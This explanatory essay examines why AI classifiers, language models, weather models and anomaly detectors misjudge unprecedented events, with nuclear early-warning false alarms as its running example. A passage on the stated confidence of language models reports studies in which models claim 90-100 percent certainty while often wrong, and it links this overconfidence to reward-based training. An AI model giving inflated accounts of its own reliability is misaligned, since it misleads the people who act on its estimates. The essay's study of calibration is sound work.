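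2. In that last region, each class's raw output rises or falls at a constant rate as α grows. The rows of V differ, so for almost every direction one class has the highest rate.
3. The lead of that class over every other class grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns a growing lead into a confidence that approaches 100 percent.

With two classes and a lead that grows by 0.2 per unit of distance, the confidence is 88 percent at a distance of 10 and 99.995 percent at 50. The proof doesn't determine which class wins, so a missile detector could assign the same high confidence to "no missile".

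Hein and colleagues also tested this on trained networks by multiplying every pixel in images of random noise by an increasing factor until the network gave some class 99.9 percent confidence. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained to read handwritten digits, compared with 8.1 for one trained to recognise ten kinds of object in photographs.

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the raw outputs by a constant before applying softmax. Dividing 10, 5 and 0 by five lowers the top class's confidence from 99.3 to 67 percent. Engineers choose the constant so that the percentages match observed frequencies on familiar data. As inputs move farther from that data, the top class's lead grows without limit, so dividing by five only means that an input must be about five times as far away to reach the same confidence. Rejecting low-confidence predictions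 doesn't help either, because the classifier's confidence on these inputs is high.

The units of an older design, the radial basis function network, respond to how close the input is to particular training examples, and the response fades quickly with distance. When an input is far from every example, all the raw outputs are close to zero and softmax divides the confidence almost equally among the classes. Hein and colleagues derived how far away the input must be for the division to be equal within any chosen margin. An equal division is much better than a false 99.9 percent, but an operator couldn't use it as a probability, because if the two classes were "attack" and "no attack", the network would put the chance of an attack at 50 percent.

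### How far the theorem reaches in practice

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, whereas a pixel or a radar reading has a maximum. Networks can be overconfident even within that limit. When Hein and colleagues limited their enlarged noise images to the permitted brightness range, ordinary networks still gave more than 95 percent confidence to at least 98.7 percent of them.

They also measured the network's average confidence in its top class on ordinary images from other collections. As a remedy, they added noise images to the training data and trained the network to spread its confidence evenly across the classes, both on those images and on the nearby variants that produced the highest confidence. The last column of the table shows the effect of this training.

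| Network learned to recognise | Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits | 99% | 99% |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 65% | 24% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 82% | 75% |
| Ten kinds of object | The same ten kinds | 95% | 95% |
| Ten kinds of object | House numbers | 80% | 26% |
| Ten kinds of object | Other kinds of object | 76% | 76% |

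The remedy barely reduced accuracy and worked well on images that looked nothing like the training data. It helped little with letters, which resemble digits, and not at all with photographs of other objects. Warning systems mostly have to handle these harder cases, because a signal that causes a false missile alarm usually resembles a missile's in some way.

The theorem also doesn't apply to every current design. Many networks, including most language models, use layer normalisation or a close variant, which rescales the network's internal values to a standard size for each input. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that the raw outputs then stay within fixed limits however extreme the input is, so confidence can't come arbitrarily close to 100 percent. The limits may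 still be wide, and with two possible answers, a raw output 10 higher than the other already gives 99.995 percent confidence. Batch normalisation, a related technique that takes its scale from the training data, doesn't guarantee such limits.

### New inputs that look familiar

In October 1979, an American radar tracked a rocket body that looked to the system like a missile from a submarine, not like an extreme reading. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that we can't expect a classifier trained only to tell known classes apart to recognise such an input as new. A program trained to separate cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes a dog from both, so it may confidently label a dog a truck.

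Engineers usually try to detect new kinds of input by checking either the classifier's confidence or its features, the numbers that the network computes just before the raw outputs. They expect a new input to leave the classifier undecided between the classes, or to produce features far from those of the training data. Li and colleagues object that the first method measures uncertainty about which known label to assign, and the second measures whether the input looks unusual in the respects that matter for choosing a label. Either measurement can be normal for something entirely new.

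To find out how much of the problem better methods could solve, Li and colleagues built a detector they call an oracle. They extracted features from four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, for familiar images and for images from three other collections. They then trained a linear classifier on these features to tell familiar images from new ones. A real warning system couldn't do this, because it would need examples of the new inputs in advance. Even the oracle couldn't separate the two groups cleanly on the harder collections, and they treat its remaining error as a limit for any method that uses those features.

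The usual measure in these tests is AUROC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen new input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 percent accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. A standard feature-distance method achieved an AUROC of 0.537, so it was nearly useless for detecting that the dogs were new.

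Confidence was not much better at detecting new images. Across 14 ImageNet models, Li and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that 95 percent of familiar images passed as familiar. On average, more than 60 percent of the new images passed too. Familiar photographs that showed several objects got low confidence because more than one label was correct. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) likewise warns that some familiar inputs always have high uncertainty and some new ones low uncertainty.

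Li and colleagues went through the popular remedies and found problems with each:

- Combining confidence with features helped on some collections of images and not on others.
- Training the network to be uncertain on a set of unrelated images improved detection in most tests, but cost more than 10 percent in accuracy on familiar objects under changed conditions, such as noisy pictures.
- Methods that measure how unsure a model is of its own settings, for instance by comparing several networks, got worse as the familiar training data grew. With more data the networks agree with one another, including about inputs they have no basis for judging.
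- An extra class for "anything else" worked only for new inputs that resembled its examples. When these were cups and skyscrapers, the network recognised bottles and cans as new but did poorly on hamsters and mice.
- Larger networks and more training data helped slowly. The largest model in the study still had an error of over 5 percent that no method using its features could remove.

Li and colleagues accept that training on a wide range of classes generally improves detection of novel inputs, and even a weak signal of novelty may be worth having. Some published failures also come from badly designed tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that one benchmark's supposedly new images included a class from the training data, and that correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. But the central argument doesn't depend on that benchmark. If a cloud reflection and a rocket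 have the same features, no calculation based on those features can tell them apart.

### The confidence that language models state

A language model also uses softmax, but applies it to the possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model writes that it is 95 percent sure, it generates that figure as part of its text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that such a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they do.

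The confidence a language model states in writing can be much higher than its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two on the same questions for models including the small Gemma-3-4B. On average, stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities. In the worst cases, the model was often wrong and its token probabilities were spread over several options, but it still wrote that it was highly confident.

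Larger models can have the same problem. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that models from six leading laboratories routinely gave confidence levels of 90 to 100 percent but were right far less often than that. The size of the effect depends on how strict the grading is. After a provisional correction to the grading, about half of the wrong answers in the buried-evidence condition still had confidence levels above 80 percent.

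The training method may be partly to blame. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites research in which models trained to imitate examples tended to be calibrated, while training that optimises for a reward made them overconfident. In the paper's own test, which involved guessing an author's age, the confidence stated by five of six leading models gave no useful indication of whether an answer was correct. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so stated confidence was better evidence of which model had produced an answer than of whether the answer was correct. This was a single, unusual task, and other tests have found stated confidence more informative.

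Open problems in mathematics are closer to unprecedented events, because nobody has solved them. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). The model picked conjectures it rated itself at least 50 percent likely to settle, and gave a probability for each. The researchers removed those that someone had already settled and those without a clear answer, which left 87. The average stated probability was 62 percent, but the model settled only nine, or 10 percent.

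The probabilities still ranked the problems usefully. The model settled 3 of the 61 problems it had rated between 50 and 69 percent, 3 of the 17 in the seventies, and 3 of the 8 in the eighties. It failed on the only one it had rated at 90 percent. The AUROC was 0.714, meaning that in a random pairing of a problem the model settled with one it did not, the settled problem had the higher rating about 71 percent of the time. An operator could sensibly use such numbers to decide which alerts to examine first, but not to estimate how likely an alert is to be real.

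Part of the gap results from the design. The model kept only the problems to which it gave a high probability, and selecting the highest estimates also selects some of the largest overestimates. But alarms involve the same kind of selection. People see an alert only when the score is high, so errors that raise the score are more common among alerts than among all the detector's judgements.

Language models sometimes report suitably low confidence when they have no way of knowing the answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 of which could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these 50, most models reported about 25 percent confidence, which is right for a guess among four options. The better models were slightly underconfident,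 because they guessed correctly more than a quarter of the time.

To score the answers, ffrench-Constant and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25 percent.

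These results show that a model can recognise a question it has no information about. But each question had four options and only one right answer, so 25 percent was a natural confidence level for a model that didn't know. A question such as "is this an attack?" has no similar default. Splitting confidence equally between yes and no would give 50 percent, which is tens of thousands of times higher than the prior in the earlier example.

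### Probabilities for rare events

Tests on news and prediction markets are more relevant to warnings, because the outcomes are uncertain when the model answers. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were reasonably well calibrated when they gave an event less than a 10 percent chance, and overconfident when they rated it likely. One model, Qwen-32B, gave near-certain probabilities to events that happened only half the time. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites another 2025 test, on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, in which leading models were also overconfident and mostly did worse than a forecast that always gave the base rate.

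The good result below 10 percent is only partly reassuring, because that range includes both 1 in 20 and 1 in 100,000, and a model could confuse the two without affecting the result much. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests models on simulated worlds, notes that good calibration over all questions does not carry over well to rare events. In its simulations, models set their upper limits too low over longer timescales, giving too little probability to extreme outcomes. This differs from the exaggerated certainty in the mathematics study.

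*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports both kinds of error in a test of whether models could predict the escalation of armed conflicts. The older model GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, which get a lot of news coverage. It missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A version of Llama, an open model, predicted escalation every time for conflicts that get little coverage, so neither model was distinguishing one case from another.

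GPT-4o was right in 115 of the 120 cases, or 96 percent, but it missed all five escalations. A simple statistical model that wasn't given the countries' names caught all five. It was less accurate overall because it also raised about 17 false alarms, judging by its published score.

### Weather records that forecasts missed

AI weather models offer the best evidence on how novelty can lead to a missed event, because the weather breaks a record somewhere every year. Traditional forecasting models solve equations for how the atmosphere moves, while AI models learn from a few decades of past weather. By the mid-2020s, the AI models were often more accurate on average.

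In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues simulated an unprecedented event by withholding strong tropical cyclones from an AI model, FourCastNet. They trained one version on all the weather data from 1979 to 2015, and others on the same data with Category 3 to 5 cyclones removed, either worldwide or in a single ocean basin. They then tested the versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

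All versions were about equally accurate for global weather, so an ordinary test would not have revealed what was missing from the training data. But the version trained without any strong cyclones could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. Removing strong storms from only one region reduced accuracy less, and Sun and colleagues concluded that the model showed promise in learning from strong storms in one region to forecast them in another.

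*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results for real weather records. It compared three AI models with HRES, the European weather centre's high-resolution physics-based model. The AI models mostly did better over all forecasts, but HRES did better on heat, cold and wind records at nearly all forecast ranges (summarised in the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, 2026). The AI models underestimated both how often the weather would break records and by how much, and their forecasts of intensity got worse as the margin over the old record grew (Carbon Brief, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called this a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models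 too quickly.

Two replies in October 2026 disputed the explanation. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out that the AI models in the study each gave a single forecast, and that a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40°C and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42. The average is 39, which is below the record even though the chance of breaking it is 50 percent. If we look only at the days that broke the record, even a perfect forecast of the average will seem too low, so the underprediction doesn't prove that the models can't extrapolate.

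A fairer test uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together show how likely each outcome is. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the European centre's physics-based ensemble on weather over land in 2022. The AI ensembles did better on heat and cold records in almost every comparison. Their advantage on heat grew as temperatures went further beyond the record, while their advantage on wind shrank as wind speeds did the same. Changing the dataset used to represent the actual weather could reverse the ranking of single-forecast models.

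Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) came to a similar conclusion about heat in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. In 39 to 45 percent of record-breaking cases, the actual temperature was higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for the AI model WeatherNext2. The physics-based ensemble's raw forecasts also predicted records too rarely, while WeatherNext2 predicted them about as often as they happened.

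These replies greatly weaken the general claim that AI models fail beyond the historical record, but they don't overturn the cyclone experiment, because the records in question were local. A temperature that is new for one place in a given month may be ordinary a few hundred kilometres away, and a model can learn from those other places. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) also found that newer AI models improved forecasts of 178 tropical cyclones, but nobody had removed strong storms from their training data. A warning centre that has never detected a conventional missile attack is like a place with a new heat record, since it can use recordings from other countries. No recordings of a nuclear attack exist anywhere, so a system meant to detect one is like the version of FourCastNet trained without any strong cyclones.

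## What an anomaly detector can guarantee

Without recordings of a nuclear attack, engineers can't train a classifier to recognise one, but they can record normal conditions and look for departures from them. An anomaly is an observation that is unusual compared with normal data, whatever its cause. An anomaly detector is a program that scores how unusual each new observation is, so it needs no examples of the catastrophe. An unprecedented event makes this easier in one respect, because the normal records can't contain an unnoticed example of it. Computer-security engineers can't be sure that their records are free of attacks, since last month's network logs may include undiscovered intrusions.

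Axelsson contrasts anomaly detection with signature detection, in which designers list in advance the behaviour that should set off the alarm. In a large US test of signature-based programs, detection rates fell sharply for kinds of attack the programs' designers had not seen. An anomaly detector might catch such attacks. But if it keeps learning while in use, an attacker can gradually train it to classify the attack as normal.

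### From normal data to a threshold

Engineers first collect observations from normal periods and divide them into a training set and a calibration set. They use the training set to build a scoring rule. The score may be a distance, such as how far a new observation lies from the most similar training examples, or it may come from a model. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that forecasts the next reading, and the score is the size of the forecast error.

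The last step is to choose a threshold. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) points out that people often do this by intuition or by looking at a graph, so they don't know how often the detector will flag normal observations. The calibration set solves this problem.

### Ranking the new score

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse a method that compares the new score with the n scores in the calibration set:

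p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme) ÷ (n + 1)

Suppose the calibration set contains 999 quiet days. If four of them had scores at least as extreme as today's, the p-value is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.005. If none did, it is 0.001, the smallest value possible with 999 days.

If the alarm sounds only when the p-value is 0.001, it will sound on at most 1 normal day in 1,000. The proof is short:

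1. Assume that today is normal and resembles the calibration days, in the sense that the 1,000 scores were equally likely to arrive in any order. Statisticians call this exchangeability.
2. Today's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000.
3. The p-value is 0.001 only if today's score is the most extreme, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Ties raise the p-value, so they can only make false alarms rarer.

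The proof works for any scoring rule. If the rule gave each day a random score, the alarm would still sound on only 1 normal day in 1,000, but it would be no more likely to sound on the day of an attack. The guarantee limits only the false-alarm rate, and the hit rate depends on the scoring rule.

The limit is also an average over all the calibration sets engineers could have collected, but a warning centre has only one. With 999 cases and a threshold of 0.001, a formula cited by Bates and colleagues gives a 14 percent chance that the detector's true false-alarm rate is more than double the limit, and a 5 percent chance that it is more than triple. They also derive a correction that makes the p-values valid for at least 90 percent of calibration sets. With 1,000 cases, this correction raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046.

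### False alarms per year

A false-alarm rate of 0.001 per test can mean very different things to the crew:

| How often the detector tests | Expected false alarms per year |
|---|---|
| Once a day | 0.4 |
| Once an hour | 9 |
| Once a minute | 526 |
| Every ten seconds | 3,154 |

*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) gives a practical example in which a conformal threshold on readings taken every ten seconds produces about one false alarm every three hours.

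Frequent readings also provide more calibration cases, but this only offsets the increase in tests. A month of readings at ten-second intervals gives about 259,000 cases, so the smallest possible p-value is about 1 in 259,000. The detector also runs about 259,000 tests a month, so the lowest rate it can guarantee is about one false alarm a month. In general, the method can't guarantee fewer than about one false alarm in a period as long as its calibration record. In the earlier missile example, an even chance that an alarm was real required no more than one false alarm in about 277 years, so engineers would need about that many years of normal data.

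Software can produce smaller p-values by fitting a smooth curve to the calibration scores and extending it beyond the highest one. Hennhöfer and colleagues include this option in their software but warn that it has no guarantee when the number of cases is limited. A p-value of one in a million from 999 calibration cases depends on the curve's shape where there are no data.

Another approach is to limit the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from a batch of m tests, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is no more than k/m times the target share, and flags the k cases with the smallest p-values. With 1,000 tests and a target of 10 percent, a single anomaly would need a p-value of 0.0001 to be flagged, but the smallest that 999 calibration cases can produce is 0.001. At least ten cases would have to reach that value in the same batch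 before any were flagged. The procedure therefore suits a bank screening for fraud better than a centre watching for one catastrophe.

Conformal martingales are designed for continuous monitoring. The detector starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it after every test by a factor that is large when the p-value is small. As long as conditions stay normal, the bets are fair, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent, however long the detector runs. (The p-values must meet a stricter condition than for a single test, because each has to be valid given the earlier ones.)

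In one version the factor is 0.5 divided by the square root of the p-value. A p-value of 0.001 multiplies the stake by about 16, so two in a row at the start would take it past 100. But most normal readings shrink the stake. After 100 normal readings the stake is typically about four billionths, and reaching 100 would then take nine p-values of 0.001 in a row. Hennhöfer and colleagues offer a variant that repeatedly restarts the betting to stay sensitive to later changes.

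### Drift and seasons

All these guarantees fail if normal conditions change. Suppose Soviet engineers had calibrated such a detector on their satellite system's first recordings, from December 1982 to August 1983. Those months did not include an autumn equinox, so the detector's guaranteed false-alarm rate would not have applied to the reflections of 26 September.

Martinez Gil and colleagues show that such changes can push the false-alarm rate above the threshold by at most the average of a set of distances. Each distance is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the probabilities of different sequences of scores change when today's score is swapped with a past one. If the average is 0.05, a threshold of 0.001 allows a false-alarm rate of up to 5.1 percent, or one false alarm about every 20 days instead of every 1,000.

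One remedy is to give more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble current conditions. If cloudy days have become more common, engineers can count past cloudy days more heavily. Weighting can't make up for conditions missing from the record, such as the equinox. It also reduces precision, because 999 cases with an average weight of 0.1 count as only about 100, and the smallest p-value rises to 0.01.

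Martinez Gil and colleagues update the weights continuously. On seven collections of time series, with one of their forecasting models, this reduced the average calibration error from 3.8 to 2.5 percentage points. The improvement is worthwhile, but an error of 2.5 points, measured at the thresholds that detected anomalies best, is large compared with a target of 0.1 percent. Their method also adapts quickly to a new abnormal pattern, which they consider an advantage because it avoids repeated alarms. However, this adaptation could also make the detector treat a slowly developing threat as normal.

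### Anomalies that are not attacks

A p-value of 0.001 is the probability of a score at least this extreme on a normal day. It is easily misread as a 99.9 percent probability of catastrophe, but it provides only the false-alarm rate in Bayes' rule. With the prior from the earlier missile example, the probability of an attack would be only about 1 percent, even if the detector caught every attack.

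Even 1 percent is probably too high, because the guarantee applies only to days that resemble the calibration days. The stray test software of 1979, the faulty chip of 1980 and the falling rocket body were all real anomalies, and a good detector should have flagged them. Suppose something harmless but new happens on 1 day in 1,000 and the detector flags it every time. Adding these alarms to the chance false alarms gives about 1 false alarm every 500 days, and the probability of an attack after an alarm falls to 0.5 percent. More calibration data would remove only the chance false alarms. Even with a threshold of one in a million, the harmless new events would hold the probability to about 1 percent.

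Axelsson's example of a computer installation with two intrusions a day shows the same problem with a much more common event. Each intrusion affects about ten of the million daily log records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 groups a day, each with a prior probability of 2 in 100,000 of being an intrusion. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector raises about 100 false alarms a day. Even if it catches both intrusions, only about 2 percent of its alarms are real.

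A conformal detector would need 99,999 calibration cases to reach the false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 that this installation requires. The installation produces that many in a day, but one day's logs would not represent weekends or software updates.

Axelsson also compared this requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high, while the best signature-based programs came close to meeting the requirement. These results date from the 1990s, and those for anomaly detection came from a single study, so they are weak evidence about current software.

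### Why low density is a poor sign of danger

Many anomaly detectors use probability density, which is probability per unit of measurement, as their score. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that treating low-density readings as suspicious can fail even when the density is known perfectly, because density depends on how the data are represented.

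Suppose a sensor measures signal strength in watts, and the probability density is 0.05 per watt at 1 watt and 0.002 per watt at 100 watts. The stronger signal then looks 25 times as unusual as the weaker one. If engineers record the same signals on a logarithmic scale, such as decibels, high values are squeezed together, which multiplies the density at each reading by the reading in watts, apart from a constant factor. The densities become proportional to 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and 0.002 × 100 = 0.2, so the stronger signal now looks four times as typical.

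Le Lan and Dinh prove that changing the representation, without losing any information, can give the data almost any pattern of densities, including one that reverses the ranking. Their example is an image in which almost all pixels are near-black and a few are white. The white pixels stand out to a person. However, both groups have the same density, because the near-black pixels are about a thousand times as common but spread over a thousand times as many shades. A density-based detector would flag a particular dark grey instead of the white pixels.

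A more reliable score divides the density under normal conditions by the density under an explicit alternative. Changing the units multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. However, the alternative is a guess about what anomalies look like, and the main attraction of anomaly detection was that it didn't need one.

Engineers rarely distort their data on purpose, but ordinary images can cause the same trouble. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested generative models, which learn the distribution of their training data and can produce new examples. The table shows one model's results in bits per dimension. A lower number means that the model assigns the images a higher likelihood.

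| Model trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of object | The same ten kinds | 3.46 |
| Ten kinds of object | House numbers | 2.39 |
| Clothing | Clothing | 2.96 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.83 |

In both cases the model assigned a higher likelihood to the foreign images than to new images of the kind it was trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the pictures of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the pictures of objects but vary less, so they lie near the centre of the distribution, where the density is high. Making any picture greyer raised its density, and images of a single uniform colour had the highest density. A broken sensor with a constant output might therefore appear highly normal. Averaging five separately trained models did not help.

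A detector could also flag unusually high densities, which would catch many of the house numbers, but Le Lan and Dinh show that a change of representation can make this test fail too. Other corrections work on some data and fail on others. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares several for a model trained on images of clothing. Plain density had an AUROC of 0.165 for handwritten digits, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Correcting for image complexity raised this to 0.932, but it reduced the AUROC for random noise, which plain density had detected perfectly, to 0.490.

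### Learning to detect the unseen

If density is unreliable, switching to another score may not make detection reliable for every kind of event. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Lu (2024) prove that in several settings no algorithm can learn to detect unseen classes reliably, although they add that some of the conditions may not hold in practice.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that the task can be impossible even if the event never produces the same observation as normal conditions. Any finite set of normal examples leaves gaps, and a new observation in a gap could be either the event or a normal case not seen before. A detector may miss the event if it treats the gaps as normal, or raise constant false alarms if it treats them as dangerous.

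They also show that if a share s of all cases are events, every learning method has an expected error rate of at least s × (1 − s) in some situations. For an event that occurs on 1 day in 100,000, this minimum is almost exactly 1 in 100,000, which is also the error rate of an alarm that never sounds. In those situations, even the best method is hardly more accurate than having no alarm.

The results are more encouraging if engineers know something about the event or about normal conditions. Each row of the table also assumes that the event and normal conditions never produce the same observation.

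| What engineers know in advance | Can a detector learn the difference? | Can they say beforehand how much data it needs? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Not in general | No |
| Events lie more than a known distance from all normal cases | Yes | Yes, if the range of normal cases has a known maximum size |
| The density of normal cases, or of events, changes no faster than a known rate | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
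| Normal cases form a region without dents or holes | Not in general, with two or more measurements | No |
| The same, and normal cases have a density, so they can't pile up on the region's edge | Yes | Not in general |

For the second row, the detector draws a ball around each normal example, with the known distance as its radius, and sounds the alarm for anything outside all the balls. It never misses an event, because no event can lie inside a ball. It raises many false alarms at first, but these become rarer as more normal examples fill the gaps.

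Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work better than the impossibility results imply because real data often meet conditions like these. For an unprecedented event, the distance has to come from theory. Physics can provide a distance between a rocket and an empty sky, since any ballistic missile must produce a great deal of heat and reach a high speed. But the first missile of an attack may look just like a test missile during the first minutes of flight, so physics can't provide a distance between an attack and a test. When normal cases and events overlap in this way, no amount of normal data will let a detector separate them perfectly.

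## Allowing for faults in the system, and checking one sensor against another

Every probability calculated so far depends on what we assume about the warning system's hit rate, its false-alarm rate and the harmless things that can set it off. Someone may have left out a cause, measured a rate badly or made an arithmetic mistake, and the calculated probabilities don't allow for this. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much such mistakes matter for estimates of catastrophic risk.

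### Probabilities that hold only if the argument is sound

Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, this is the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X stands for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the probability we want is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe given that its argument is sound, which is one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

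Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff got the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time when giving drugs. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Many of these errors are harmless, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often a risk estimate is badly wrong. But they make it hard to believe that a long calculation has less than a one in a billion chance of a serious flaw.

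A model can also fail because it leaves something out. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics and knew the stakes were high. They still expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7.

The safety case for RHIC, an American particle collider, had a flaw that nobody noticed until the machine had been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The corrected risk estimate was lower than the original, so finding a flaw doesn't mean the danger was greater. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes a similar history at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider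 in the foreseeable future could produce a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might, and the laboratory then changed its main safety argument twice by 2008.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a mistake could just as well mean that the catastrophe is less likely than the report claims. But there is very little room below an estimate of one in a billion, so almost any correction raises it. The reverse holds for estimates close to certainty. An alert that shows 99.9 percent has almost no room above it, so allowing for mistakes will nearly always lower the figure.

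The argument may also seem to prove too much. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, so perhaps we should never drop one. Ord and colleagues reply that a dropped pencil has no plausible way of doing this, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel out. The designer of an alarm can't dismiss faults this way, because the mechanisms are known. Sunlight, stray test software and a cheap chip have all put false attacks on screens.

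They accept that their own argument could also be flawed. Even with a 90 percent chance that we should take the report at face value, the remaining 10 percent would raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### A cause that nobody listed

The formula is easier to apply to alarms than to colliders. If a fault caused an alarm, the alarm is no evidence about the enemy, so the probability of an attack is the same as it was before the alarm. With colliders, nobody knows the chance of a disaster if the physicists' safety argument is wrong.

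In the basic example from earlier, the probability of an attack is 1 in 100,000 on any day, and ordinary background sets off the alarm on 1 quiet day in 1,000. Now add a 1 percent chance that something is happening today that the designers didn't list and that looks exactly like an attack to the sensor. Attacks and the unlisted cause both set off the alarm 99 percent of the time. In a million such days, we would expect:

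- about 10 alarms from attacks
- about 9,900 alarms from the unlisted cause
- about 990 alarms from ordinary background

Only about 10 of the 10,900 alarms are real, so the probability of an attack given an alarm is about 0.09 percent. It was about 1 percent without the unlisted cause.

Confidence in an alarm should take into account the probability of a fault given that the alarm has sounded. An unlisted cause had a 1 percent chance before the alarm, but the alarm is itself evidence of a fault. Of the 10,900 alarms, 9,900 come from the unlisted cause, so its probability is now 91 percent, and subtracting one percent from the confidence the system shows would be too small a correction. There is a 9 percent chance that the signal has a cause the designers allowed for, and if it does, the probability of an attack is about 1 percent. Multiplying the two again gives a 0.09 percent probability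 of an attack.

| Daily chance of an unlisted cause | Probability of attack, background alarm on 1 day in 1,000 | Probability of attack, background alarm on 1 day in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.97% | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.50% | 0.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.09% | 0.10% |

As with the anomaly detector, cutting the ordinary false alarms a thousandfold does little unless unlisted causes are about as rare as attacks.

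A 1 percent chance every day would produce a false alarm about every 100 days, which a crew would soon notice. By the 95 percent standard used earlier, 1,000 days without such an alarm limits the average chance to about 0.3 percent a day. But the chance could be much higher than average on a few days, such as when engineers have just changed the software or started a test on the live computers, or when a new satellite is in its first autumn. The alarms of 1979 and 1983 happened in circumstances like these, and on such days even 1 percent may be too low.

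### Satellites and radars together

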